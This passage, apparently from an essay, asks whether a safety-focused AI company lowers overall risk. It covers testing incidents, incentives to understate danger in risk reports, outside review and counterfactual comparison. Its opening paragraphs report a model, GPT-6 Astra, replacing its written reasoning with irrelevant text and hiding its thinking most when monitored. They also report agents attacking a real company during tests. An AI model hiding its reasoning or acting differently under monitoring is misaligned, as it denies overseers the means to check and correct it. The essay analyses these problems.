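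A contractor had told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation but had left them connected to the internet. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it was fairly confident the internet it saw was simulated. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knew they were attacking a real company. This difference may mean that Anthropic's models are better behaved, or only that its testers gave them false information and OpenAI's did not.

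It is also getting harder to tell such cases apart. Researchers rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can replace this reasoning with irrelevant text and still solve the problem. According to Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, Astra hides its thinking most when it knows someone is monitoring it. If models learn to do this routinely, both careful and careless companies will lose one of their main safety methods.

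We can't rank the companies by counting accidents, because a company that runs more tests and reports more of its failures will appear to have more accidents. None of these accidents killed anyone, but Anthropic's mistakes were basic, and Amodei has come close to admitting that the summer's accidents were avoidable. Much of a careful company's advantage is supposed to come from doing routine work well under pressure, and Anthropic didn't always do that.

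### Pressure to find no danger

The company that estimates Q is usually the one that wants to go ahead. Karnofsky has described how this affected Anthropic under its old policy. The higher capability thresholds required safeguards that he saw no way to build in time. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company and, he thought, done little good for the public. He therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company reached any unreasonable conclusions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

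Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for version 3.0 of the policy. A Risk Report is meant to describe the risk, whatever it is, and bad news no longer triggers an automatic pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier. It probably will, because staff can now report a danger without having to stop the company's main work. However, Anthropic could still lose customers or draw in regulators if it reports a serious danger.

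The new policy also shifts some of the pressure onto Anthropic's comparison of itself with rivals. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept its old promise and then used the exception for reckless competitors, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. It now has a similar reason whenever it defends a dangerous release by pointing to what others are doing. It can make the gap between R and Q look larger by overrating its own safeguards or underrating its competitors' safeguards, which it knows much less about.

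Outside reviewers could correct this, but Karnofsky thinks suitable ones are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the organisations that might do the work, and could become major donors to them. Government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices. A reviewer could check the estimate of Q, but would also need access to the competitors to check R.

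### The comparison nobody can make

Nobody has measured what would have happened without the careful entrant, because the only history we can observe includes Anthropic. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made OpenAI more careful, or they might have kept losing the same arguments. The investors' money might have gone to a less careful company, or to no AI company at all, leaving the others with one fewer rival to race. Each of these possibilities gives a different R, and someone who already approves of Anthropic can easily choose the worst one as the comparison.

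Even good evidence about one effect would not show whether the overall danger fell. The spread of safety policies suggests that Anthropic lowered the risk from its rivals, but we would also need to know how much sooner those rivals released their models because Anthropic was competing with them. If superintelligence arrived a month earlier, that could matter more than a well-written policy, or hardly at all, depending on how much safety researchers would have learned in that month.

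A company could make this question easier to study by writing down, before each major release, how it expects competitors to respond, including which safeguards they will copy and whether they will speed up their own releases. Outsiders could then compare these forecasts with what happened. After several releases, we would know whether the company tends to overestimate its good influence, though we still couldn't observe what would have happened if it had never existed.
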